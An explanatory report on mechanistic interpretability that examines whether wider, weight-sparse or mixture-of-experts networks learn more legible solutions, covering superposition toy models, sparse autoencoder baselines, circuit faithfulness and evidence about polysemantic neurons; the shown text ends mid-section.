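# Does giving a neural network more freedom make what it learns easier or harder to read?

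## What are degrees of freedom, and what makes a learned solution legible?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs fit a body of data, but nobody writes down how the finished network reaches its answers. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out from the weights and from the numbers that pass through the network when it runs. This is much easier in some networks than in others. For example, one network may have a single internal unit that tracks whether the text is in French, while another may spread the same information over many units that also track other things.

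Designers have some influence over how legible a learned solution is, because they choose the network's shape before training. They can make it wider, allow more possible connections, add gates that switch parts on and off, or divide it into experts that handle different inputs. Each change gives training more freedom, but it is not obvious whether that makes the solution easier or harder to read. Training might give each concept its own place in the network, or it might produce a more intricate solution that fits the data slightly better.

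### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. For each token it carries a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Every layer reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is a running sum of what the earlier layers have contributed.

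Layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between tokens: each attention head, working at one token, gives the tokens up to that point a weight and copies over a weighted average of what it finds there. Feedforward layers, or MLPs, work on each token by itself and hold roughly two thirds of the weights. Leaving attention aside, a feedforward layer changes a token's residual stream h to

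h′ = h + B·σ(A·γ(h) + a) + b

Here A and B are weight matrices, a and b are lists of offsets, and γ rescales the stream to a standard size. The function σ acts on each number separately, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and turning most negative ones into nearly zero.

Each row of A belongs to one hidden unit of the layer, here called a neuron. The neuron multiplies the rescaled stream by its row of A, adds its offset and applies σ to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies its own column of B by that activation and adds the result to the stream. A neuron therefore always writes along one fixed vector, as *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) points out. Reading a neuron means finding out which inputs make it fire and what it adds to the stream when it does.

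A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French or appearing inside a quotation. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are common, and a leading explanation for them is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, causing some interference between the features.

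### Three kinds of freedom

In this report, a degree of freedom is anything that training can set independently. This covers three different things that are easy to confuse.

The most familiar degree of freedom is the value of a weight. In a feedforward layer with 2,048 neurons and a residual stream of 512 numbers, each neuron has 512 incoming weights and 512 outgoing ones. That makes about 2.1 million weights for the layer, and doubling the neurons doubles the total. When people call one model bigger than another, they usually mean that it has more weights.

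Training can also determine which weights are nonzero. In an ordinary (dense) network practically every weight is nonzero, so there is nothing to choose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which as few as about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. After each training step they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. With this rule, a designer can enlarge the matrices while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, which gives those weights more possible positions. Gao and colleagues estimate that specifying the positions takes on the order of L log N bits, where L is the number of nonzero weights and N the number of positions available. For example, specifying 1,000 positions takes about 4,700 bits when 10,000 are available and about 11,400 when a million are.

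A network can also have freedom in which of its parts act on a given input. A gate is a learned factor, computed from the input, that scales another signal or shuts it off. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. With eight experts and two picked at a time, there are 28 possible pairs, so two tokens may pass through quite different experts. Gao and colleagues still class such models as weight-dense, because nearly all of their weights are nonzero even though most are unused on any one token. "Sparse" can therefore refer either to weights, when each unit has few connections, or to activations, when few units are active at once.

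Added freedom tends to come with a constraint. The weight-sparse models have more positions for weights but a strict limit on how many can be nonzero, and a mixture of experts has more weights but a limit on how many each token uses. We therefore can't attribute a result about either design to the extra freedom alone.

### Four ways to measure legibility

Legibility is how accurately a person or tool can describe what a part of a network does and predict the effect of changing it. Researchers have several partial measures of it.

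A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations to predict a label, such as the language of a passage. A k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons, so the smallest k that works indicates how concentrated the information is. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained such probes for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For some features, one neuron was enough. They found a neuron for French, and another for the programming language Go that fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in code in other languages. The phrase "social security" needed three neurons. Each also fires on many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from the rest.

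Another approach starts from a behaviour and looks for the smallest circuit (set of units and connections) that carries it out. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in Python code, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the fewest nodes (neurons, attention channels, and single channels that read from or write to the residual stream) that kept the loss, a measure of prediction error, below a target. They froze every other node at its average activation over the training data, which is called mean ablation. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit they found for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the answer to the end of the string. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the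 weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar loss.

The size of a circuit depends on the units used to count it. Interpretability researchers had often replaced neurons with learned features because they believed this gave sparser circuits. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feedforward neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders (described below). A smaller circuit may therefore result from a change of units rather than a simpler network.

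A more direct test is whether someone who sees only a written description of a neuron can predict when it fires. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire had AI agents describe neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy, though the comparison was with random text, which is lenient. In a stricter test, the researchers simulated the neuron's stronger activations token by token from the description and replaced the real values with the simulated ones. This undid 73% of the restorable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

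An explanation that predicts when a neuron fires may not describe what the neuron does to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to the output in two unrelated settings, when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The machine-written explanation of what makes this neuron fire doesn't mention John.

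The fourth measure is intervention, which means changing a part and checking whether the predicted effect follows. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes the part or freezes it. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed a French neuron at zero, loss rose on French text and hardly changed on other text, as their interpretation of the neuron implied. But loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000. Correctly labeling one neuron in a large model may therefore reveal little about how the whole model handles French.

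An explanation can also predict failures on new inputs, which is probably the most convincing evidence of the four. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a long enough list should dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Long lists did cause this error in both the full model and the isolated circuit, and also in dense models of similar ability.

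### How the measures come apart

A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and a low score doesn't always mean the network is hard to read. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a feature such as "living female soccer player". A network might represent it with three neurons, for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A one-neuron probe would do poorly, although all three neurons are readable. A high score can also make a neuron look more specific than it is. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw counts. Most of the other activations were on section headings, which were too rare in the probing data to affect the score.

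Gao and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in their own models. Besides counting connections, they tested whether each node in a circuit could be reduced to two values, on and off, without spoiling the result. A node that passes this test is easier to explain because the explanation can ignore its exact strength. Allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but generally made their nodes harder to reduce to on and off, though this second result was noisy.

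A more serious problem is that a small, readable circuit may misdescribe the network. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the computation the model actually performs. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main finding that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones. It also tested a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the genuine task of choosing "he" or "she" had only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but the model had never learned the nonsense task, so the search should have found no circuit for it.

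Some nodes also changed their role once the rest of the network was disabled. One classified sentences as questions in the isolated circuit but not in the full model. In a further test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The searches for circuits used only sentences in which the two people were of opposite sex, where "match the first person" and "pick the opposite of the second" give the same answer. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex, so it must mostly have been matching the first person. Yet many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that got nearly all the same-sex sentences wrong.

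A commenter who had seen similar effects elsewhere suggested that in a very large network, a search free to remove any nodes can remove sets of important ones whose effects cancel, and so produce almost any result with very few nodes left. The search therefore has degrees of freedom of its own. However, the author mostly froze removed nodes at zero, which gave smaller and perhaps less faithful circuits than freezing them at their average value, as Gao and colleagues had done. Gao and colleagues had themselves warned that this method, mean ablation, is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The criticism also concerns the method of extracting circuits, so weight-sparse training could still produce more legible networks.

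Other tools have the same weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines cross-layer transcoders, which stand in for a model's feedforward layers using learned sparse features. In a toy model whose true workings were known, these tools could rewrite a computation of several successive steps as a sum of one-step computations. They gave the right output while misrepresenting how the model reached it.

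### Sparse autoencoders and the need for a baseline

Much of the literature measures legibility through a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It takes an activation vector x, turns it into a much longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

z = f(E·x + e)

x̂ = D·z + d

E and D are learned matrices, e and d are learned offsets, and f is a function that sets most entries to zero. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z. A larger λ gives a sparser z and a worse reconstruction. Each entry of z is called a latent and has its own column of D, which is a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature, including features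 that the model keeps in superposition. Since there are tens of thousands of latents, they usually have a language model describe the latents and score the descriptions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether high scores on such tests are evidence that a model has learned legible structure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they applied the same procedure to transformers that had learned nothing. They compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several random versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random noise of the same mean and variance, either throughout or everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. As a control, they gave the trained model a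 new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had the same vector twice.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents. A language model wrote a description of each latent from passages that activated it strongly. The language model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in passages had activated the latent. For the largest model, the trained and random versions scored about the same, while the control scored close to chance.

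The examples suggest why. One latent from a randomized model fired on the token "Stark", whether in the name of the town of Starkville, a lighting company or the film character Tony Stark. Another, from an untrained model, fired on "trainers", whether people, simulators or running shoes. Latents like these are easy to describe and predict because a random network still passes on which word it received, but they are not evidence of anything learned in training. Heap and colleagues were able to separate trained from random models by measuring how widely each latent's activation spreads over distinct tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while in random models it stayed low. The trained models also had some latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. So the autoencoders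 may well find learned features in trained models, even though the average score doesn't show it. Among small models, though, the random ones did score noticeably worse.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness into the autoencoder instead. In their most successful baseline, the directions in D start out random and training can move them only a little. These autoencoders came close to fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on written descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing a model's factual answers. Stricter baselines did worse. With the directions completely frozen, the editing score fell to around 0.6, and the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder could reproduce dropped from 0.85 to 0.58. The scores therefore partly reflect what the autoencoder learned,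 but much less than a raw score of 0.9 suggests.

The same group also built artificial data from 3,200 known features represented in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four types of autoencoder they tried reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

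Baselines matter even more than usual when comparing networks with different amounts of freedom. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance, and the same argument applies to neurons. A network with ten times as many neurons has ten times as many candidates for the best French neuron, so its best score would tend to rise even if training had done nothing to make the neurons more legible. A comparison between a wide network and a narrow one therefore also needs a random network of each size as a baseline.

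### What to hold equal

Even with good baselines, a claim that one design is more legible than another is incomplete unless we state what was held equal between them. For example, we could replace the earlier feedforward layer, which has 2,048 neurons and about 2.1 million weights, with eight experts of the same size and send each token to two of them. The new layer has 16.8 million weights in total but uses only 4.2 million on any token. We could compare it with a dense layer of 16,384 neurons, which has the same total number of weights, or one of 4,096 neurons, which uses the same number per token. The experts might look more legible than one of these layers but not the other, and both findings would be correct.

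Comparing models at equal loss guards against a different error. A network that has learned less has less in it to explain, so a poor model may look legible merely because it is poor. This is why Gao and colleagues compared their sparse and dense models at similar loss, and "more legible at equal loss" is a fair summary of their result. But they estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation for training and use than dense models of comparable ability. A comparison at equal compute would be a different one, because the dense model would be far more capable.

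The same data can make a larger model look more sparse or less sparse, depending on whether we measure the share of neurons it needs or the number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which makes the larger model look sparser. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person would have to account for all of those neurons to explain a single prediction.

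## Do networks mix concepts because they lack neurons?

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that networks have too few neurons. Text and images probably have far more properties that could help a network make predictions than any layer has neurons. A network that uses many of these properties has to represent some of them with the same neurons. If this explanation is right, adding neurons should reduce this sharing and make each neuron easier to read.

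In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues turned this idea into a theory by training networks small enough to understand completely, using artificial data whose features they had chosen. They warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, so their results are not findings about today's language models. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire has since disputed that most neurons in today's language models are polysemantic.

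### The toy model

Each input is a list x of n features. Feature i is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a hidden vector h of only m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The matrix W has one column Wᵢ for each feature i, which is the direction that stores the feature in the hidden space. To estimate the feature, the model takes the dot product of the same column with h, adds an offset bᵢ, and applies ReLU to get x′ᵢ. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how heavily an error on feature i counts.

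Without the ReLU, it never pays to store more than m features. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a formula for the loss of a linear network:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. The second sum is interference. When feature i is active, the estimate of feature j picks up an error of Wᵢ·Wⱼ. At most m directions can be perpendicular in m dimensions, so any further feature has to overlap with others. A linear network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest.

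The ReLU makes some of this interference harmless. If Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative and only feature i is active, the estimate of feature j falls below zero and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct. An error arises only when both features are active, which is rare if they are sparse.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained the network to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are only 72° apart, so some of the interference is positive, and the network learned slightly negative offsets to suppress it.

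### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is easy to work out by hand. It has two equally important features, each independently equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a network with one hidden dimension and b = 0.

With weights (1, −1), the hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two estimates are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is active, h is 1 and the estimates are (1, 0), which is correct. If only the second is active, h is −1 and the estimates are (0, 1), also correct. If both are active, they cancel and h is 0, so the estimates are (0, 0) instead of (1, 1) and the squared error is 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p².

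The alternative is to store only one feature. With weights (1, 0), the network always recovers the first feature correctly and always reconstructs the second as absent, so the expected error is p. Superposition therefore has a lower expected error when 2p² < p, or when p is below 1/2. The difference is large for rare features. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension gives one fiftieth of the error.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a similar two-feature model exactly and found a third solution, in which both weights are about 1/√2. In our example, both estimates then equal (x₁ + x₂)/2. They are exact when both features are active or neither is, and each is off by 1/2 when only one feature is active, so the expected error is p(1 − p). This is always lower than the error from storing one feature alone, and it is lower than the error from the opposite weights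 once p exceeds 1/3. The threshold of 1/2 therefore applies only when the alternative is storing a single feature.

| p | Opposite weights: 2p² | One feature only: p | Equal weights: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The same example shows how superposition can make a probe's results misleading. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that with opposite weights, a linear readout of h can explain at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 99% at p = 0.01. A linear probe could therefore give a low score to a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly.

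### Ignored, shared or separate

Whether two features share a dimension depends on their importance as well as their sparsity. Suppose errors on the second feature count I times as much towards the loss as errors on the first. The loss is then Ip if the network keeps only the first feature, p if it keeps only the second, and (1 + I)p² if the two share the dimension with opposite weights. Sharing gives the lowest loss when p is below both I/(1 + I) and 1/(1 + I). For equal importance the limit is 1/2, as before. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, the limit falls to 1/11, and above it the network represents only the more important feature.

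Elhage and colleagues made the same comparison for their own features. They also trained small networks, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs on which features were active from 100% down to 1%. In both the calculation and the trained networks, the second feature was ignored in one region, stored in superposition in another and given its own dimension in a third. The boundaries between these regions looked sharp, and the researchers called this a phase change. As features become rarer, the losses of two solutions change smoothly and cross, and at that point the best weights jump from one solution to the other. In McGrath's exact solution, however, the best weights move smoothly in some places.

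Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found the same three outcomes in a different toy model. They describe them with a quantity called capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, and each in a pentagon has 2/5. The capacities add up to at most m, the layer's width. In the best solution, the most important features get a full dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between may share dimensions. Sharing helps in this model only if the features take extreme values more often than normally distributed features would (a kurtosis above 3), as sparse features often do.

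### More room does not align features with neurons

Now give the two-feature network a second hidden dimension. It can store x₁ in one hidden unit and x₂ in the other, with no interference and no error. But it can equally well store

h = ((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2)

This is the first solution rotated by 45°. The two feature directions are still perpendicular and the output is still exact, but each hidden unit now responds to both features. Any other rotation O also leaves the output unchanged, because the output depends on W only through WᵀW, and (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. An ordinary penalty on the sum of the squared weights doesn't favor the unmixed solution either, because rotation leaves that sum unchanged. Only a few of the possible angles line the features up with the hidden units, a simple case of the broader claim that entangled solutions outnumber clean ones. Adding hidden units can therefore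 remove superposition without making any unit easier to read.

Features align with units only if something makes the units' own axes special. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. One way to create one is to apply a ReLU to each hidden unit, so that h = ReLU(Wx). The solution with one feature per unit still works, but the rotated one fails. When only the second feature is active, the ReLU changes the first unit's value from −0.71 to 0, so the network outputs (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1).

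A penalty on the total size of the activations has a similar effect. When only one feature is active, the activations add up to 1 in the aligned solution and about 1.41 in the rotated one, so the penalty favours the aligned solution when features are rare.

In a transformer, the function σ acts on each feedforward neuron separately, which gives the feedforward layers a privileged basis. No such function acts on the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect any one of its numbers to have its own meaning. Researchers therefore try to read individual neurons in the feedforward layers but look for directions in the residual stream.

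A privileged basis only encourages a network to align features with neurons, though, and the network can sometimes avoid doing so. When the hidden units had adjustable offsets, the toy networks learned positive offsets that kept every unit above zero. The ReLU then had no effect, so the features could again be rotated without affecting performance. Elhage and colleagues therefore turned to a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature. Two neurons can do this for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this.

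They then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons. When features were active on at least 30% of inputs, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10% a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. The shortage of neurons was the same each time, so it can't have been the whole cause of polysemanticity. The networks left some features out when features were common, and represented several with the same neuron when they were rare.

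The choice of loss function can also affect whether a network drops features or shares neurons among them. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which 50 neurons have to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that a trained network did better than one that served 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and took this as a sign of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the advantage disappeared without the linear mixing of features in the original design. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network without this mixing, it served half of the features and dropped the others. It shared neurons only after they changed the loss to penalise large errors more heavily. When they used the fourth power of the error instead of the square, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

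### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity in individual neurons, while superposition is a claim about the directions in which a network stores its features. Shi and colleagues say that features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to a chosen accuracy. Rotating the directions together changes which features a neuron responds to but not how much the directions overlap. The network rotated by 45° therefore has polysemantic units and no superposition. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

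Chance, like rotation, can produce polysemantic neurons even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) trained networks with at least as many neurons as features, and with a penalty that pushed each feature into a single neuron. Each feature tends to end up in the neuron that happens to be most strongly connected to it at the start. With m neurons, two given features have a 1/m chance of starting out most strongly connected to the same one. In about half of these cases, their weights have opposite signs, so the ReLU can tell the features apart and both can stay in that neuron. For n features, this predicts about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

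The experiments roughly matched this formula. With 256 features, it predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096, and the expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons. Widening the layer therefore helps, but a network may need far more neurons than features to avoid polysemantic neurons. The result may depend on the training data, in which only one feature was active at a time, so features could share a neuron without interfering. Features that sometimes occur together would interfere if they shared a neuron, and training might separate them.

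A neuron may also mix inputs because the calculation requires it. The product of two numbers x and y equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and a ReLU layer can approximate the two squares with neurons that respond to x + y or x − y. Each neuron then responds to both numbers, even though there are only two numbers and plenty of neurons. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, mention another cause, in which training spreads a single feature over several neurons.

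Some apparent polysemanticity comes from how researchers measure it. A neuron that detects the word "cell" fires on texts about prisons and texts about biology, and a test that compares meanings may count these as unrelated features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic and found that about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form. This figure covers only inputs with ambiguous words, so the share in ordinary text could be much lower.

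According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much rotation, redundancy and a shortage of dimensions each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model. We therefore can't infer from a count of polysemantic neurons that a network has too few dimensions, or that adding neurons would make its neurons readable.

### What the theory predicts about adding width

The effect of extra width depends mostly on how many useful features the network doesn't yet represent. If the number of features is fixed, a wide enough layer can give each its own dimension, and superposition is no longer necessary. But Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on 400 equally important features with 30 hidden dimensions, and found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned, so the space per feature stayed the same. The theory therefore predicts that as long as there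 are many more features than dimensions, a wider network will represent more features rather than the same features more cleanly.

Real features differ in importance, and the most important ones will probably get their own dimensions first. The features that a wider network adds may be rarer than those it already had, and rare features share dimensions most easily. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear with scale, affect a constant share of features or increase. One of their working definitions of a feature was a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. That definition assumes that width eventually helps, so it isn't evidence that width helps.

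Widening a network could also make superposition less harmful without making it less common. For directions spread evenly through m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the typical interference if the number of features active at once stays the same. Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, predicted from this that loss would fall in proportion to 1/m. In open language models they measured an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. They treated tokens as the features and looked for superposition in the output layer, so their result doesn't show that interference inside the network causes the trend.

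In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a single number, m, sets both the size of the space that stores features and the number of units that might separate them. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, varied the number of neurons separately. They compressed 512 features into 64 input dimensions with a fixed random matrix and trained one layer of neurons to recover them. On average, eight features were active at once. To classify the neurons, they presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

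Adding neurons produced more monosemantic ones, as the theory suggests. But even with 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, while at low rates many neurons were polysemantic. Starting training with negative offsets also led to more monosemantic networks. A negative offset keeps a neuron inactive unless its input is strong, so weak interference from other features doesn't activate it. Even the most monosemantic networks kept roughly 64 highly polysemantic neurons, about as many as there were input dimensions, which together made a broad linear correction to the output.

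The theory therefore predicts that as a real model gets wider, it will represent more features with less interference between them, and the most important features will separate first. It predicts a falling share of polysemantic neurons only if the number of features the network uses grows more slowly than its width and training also lines those features up with individual neurons.

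## Do neurons become easier to read as networks grow?

The toy models show that a network can mix unrelated features in one neuron, but not how often real networks do this or whether they do it less as they grow. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons in image and language models are readable and that researchers had misinterpreted the main evidence against this. Cammarata, who helped produce some of that evidence, presents the argument as a working hypothesis. Goodfire and Anthropic have since published studies that support parts of it. But a study of 23 language models found that larger models need more neurons for each prediction.

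### An old image model with a new architecture

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Interpretability researchers found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a network of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn. In the new network's last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret.

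According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, the newer network was a ConvNeXt, whose design includes residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the layer's neurons. Cammarata attributes the unreadable neurons to problems in the old architecture that made the later layers overflow. If that is right, the improvement probably came from a better route for information, since the network had no more weights than before.

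Some of the jump from almost none to 99% came from better tools, which also make more of the original InceptionV1's neurons readable. But the architecture must matter too, because the original design still produced messy deep layers when Cammarata retrained it.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The main difference between these image models was that neurons became more specific as the networks grew. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

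In another experiment, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Another Chinese report, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that this layer has no residual connection, so information couldn't bypass the ten neurons. The neurons became broader rather than combining unrelated features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons makes networks combine unrelated features.

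This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks always respond to a shortage of neurons by mixing features arbitrarily, but that idea isn't part of the toy theory. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues left out some features when features were common, and mixed them heavily only when they were rare. Curves are common in images, so the theory wouldn't predict much mixing among curve detectors. The toy features were also unrelated to each other, so those networks had no similar features to merge. A better test would shrink a layer that represents many rare and unrelated things. It would also have to account for lost ability, since a layer with a 48th of its original neurons has probably learned less, which leaves less to explain.

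### What counts as one job?

The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. According to DeepTech深科技, fox faces and rising flames or jets of water also activate it, while soft, round shapes suppress it. Researchers had partly relied on synthetic images, which they adjusted to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. This method can add misleading textures. The training data contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur could appear in the synthetic image even for a neuron that detected a shape.

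Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit used to introduce superposition in *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Cammarata, Chris Olah and others. In this circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The researchers took this to mean that the network was storing the car in an unusual combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neurons read the combination. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is facing the camera. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

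Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and gradually extends to related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the inputs that activate the final neuron might think it was polysemantic, but each step in its development makes sense.

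The disagreement with superposition is therefore about why a neuron responds to several features. If a network combines features only because they rarely occur together, many other combinations would have worked almost as well, and knowing one of a neuron's features tells us little about the rest. But if a neuron takes on new features related to those it already responds to, knowing one helps us guess the others.

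Almost any two things can be called "related" if you allow enough intermediate steps, so a plausible story told afterwards is weak evidence. Watching a neuron change during training is better, because it shows whether the steps happened in that order. Testing whether an explanation predicts what will activate the neuron is better still. DeepTech深科技 describes such a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, in which AI agents used explanations of the neurons to write new texts. Some texts were meant to activate the neuron, and others were close in meaning but not meant to activate it. Among the explanations that could be evaluated, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. The explanations clearly capture something real, although about a quarter of the texts meant to activate the neuron did not do so strongly.

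### One main job in 90% of cases

Automated work on language models had given much worse results in 2023. Cammarata had started one such project at OpenAI and recalls that it found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That same year, a rater for Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

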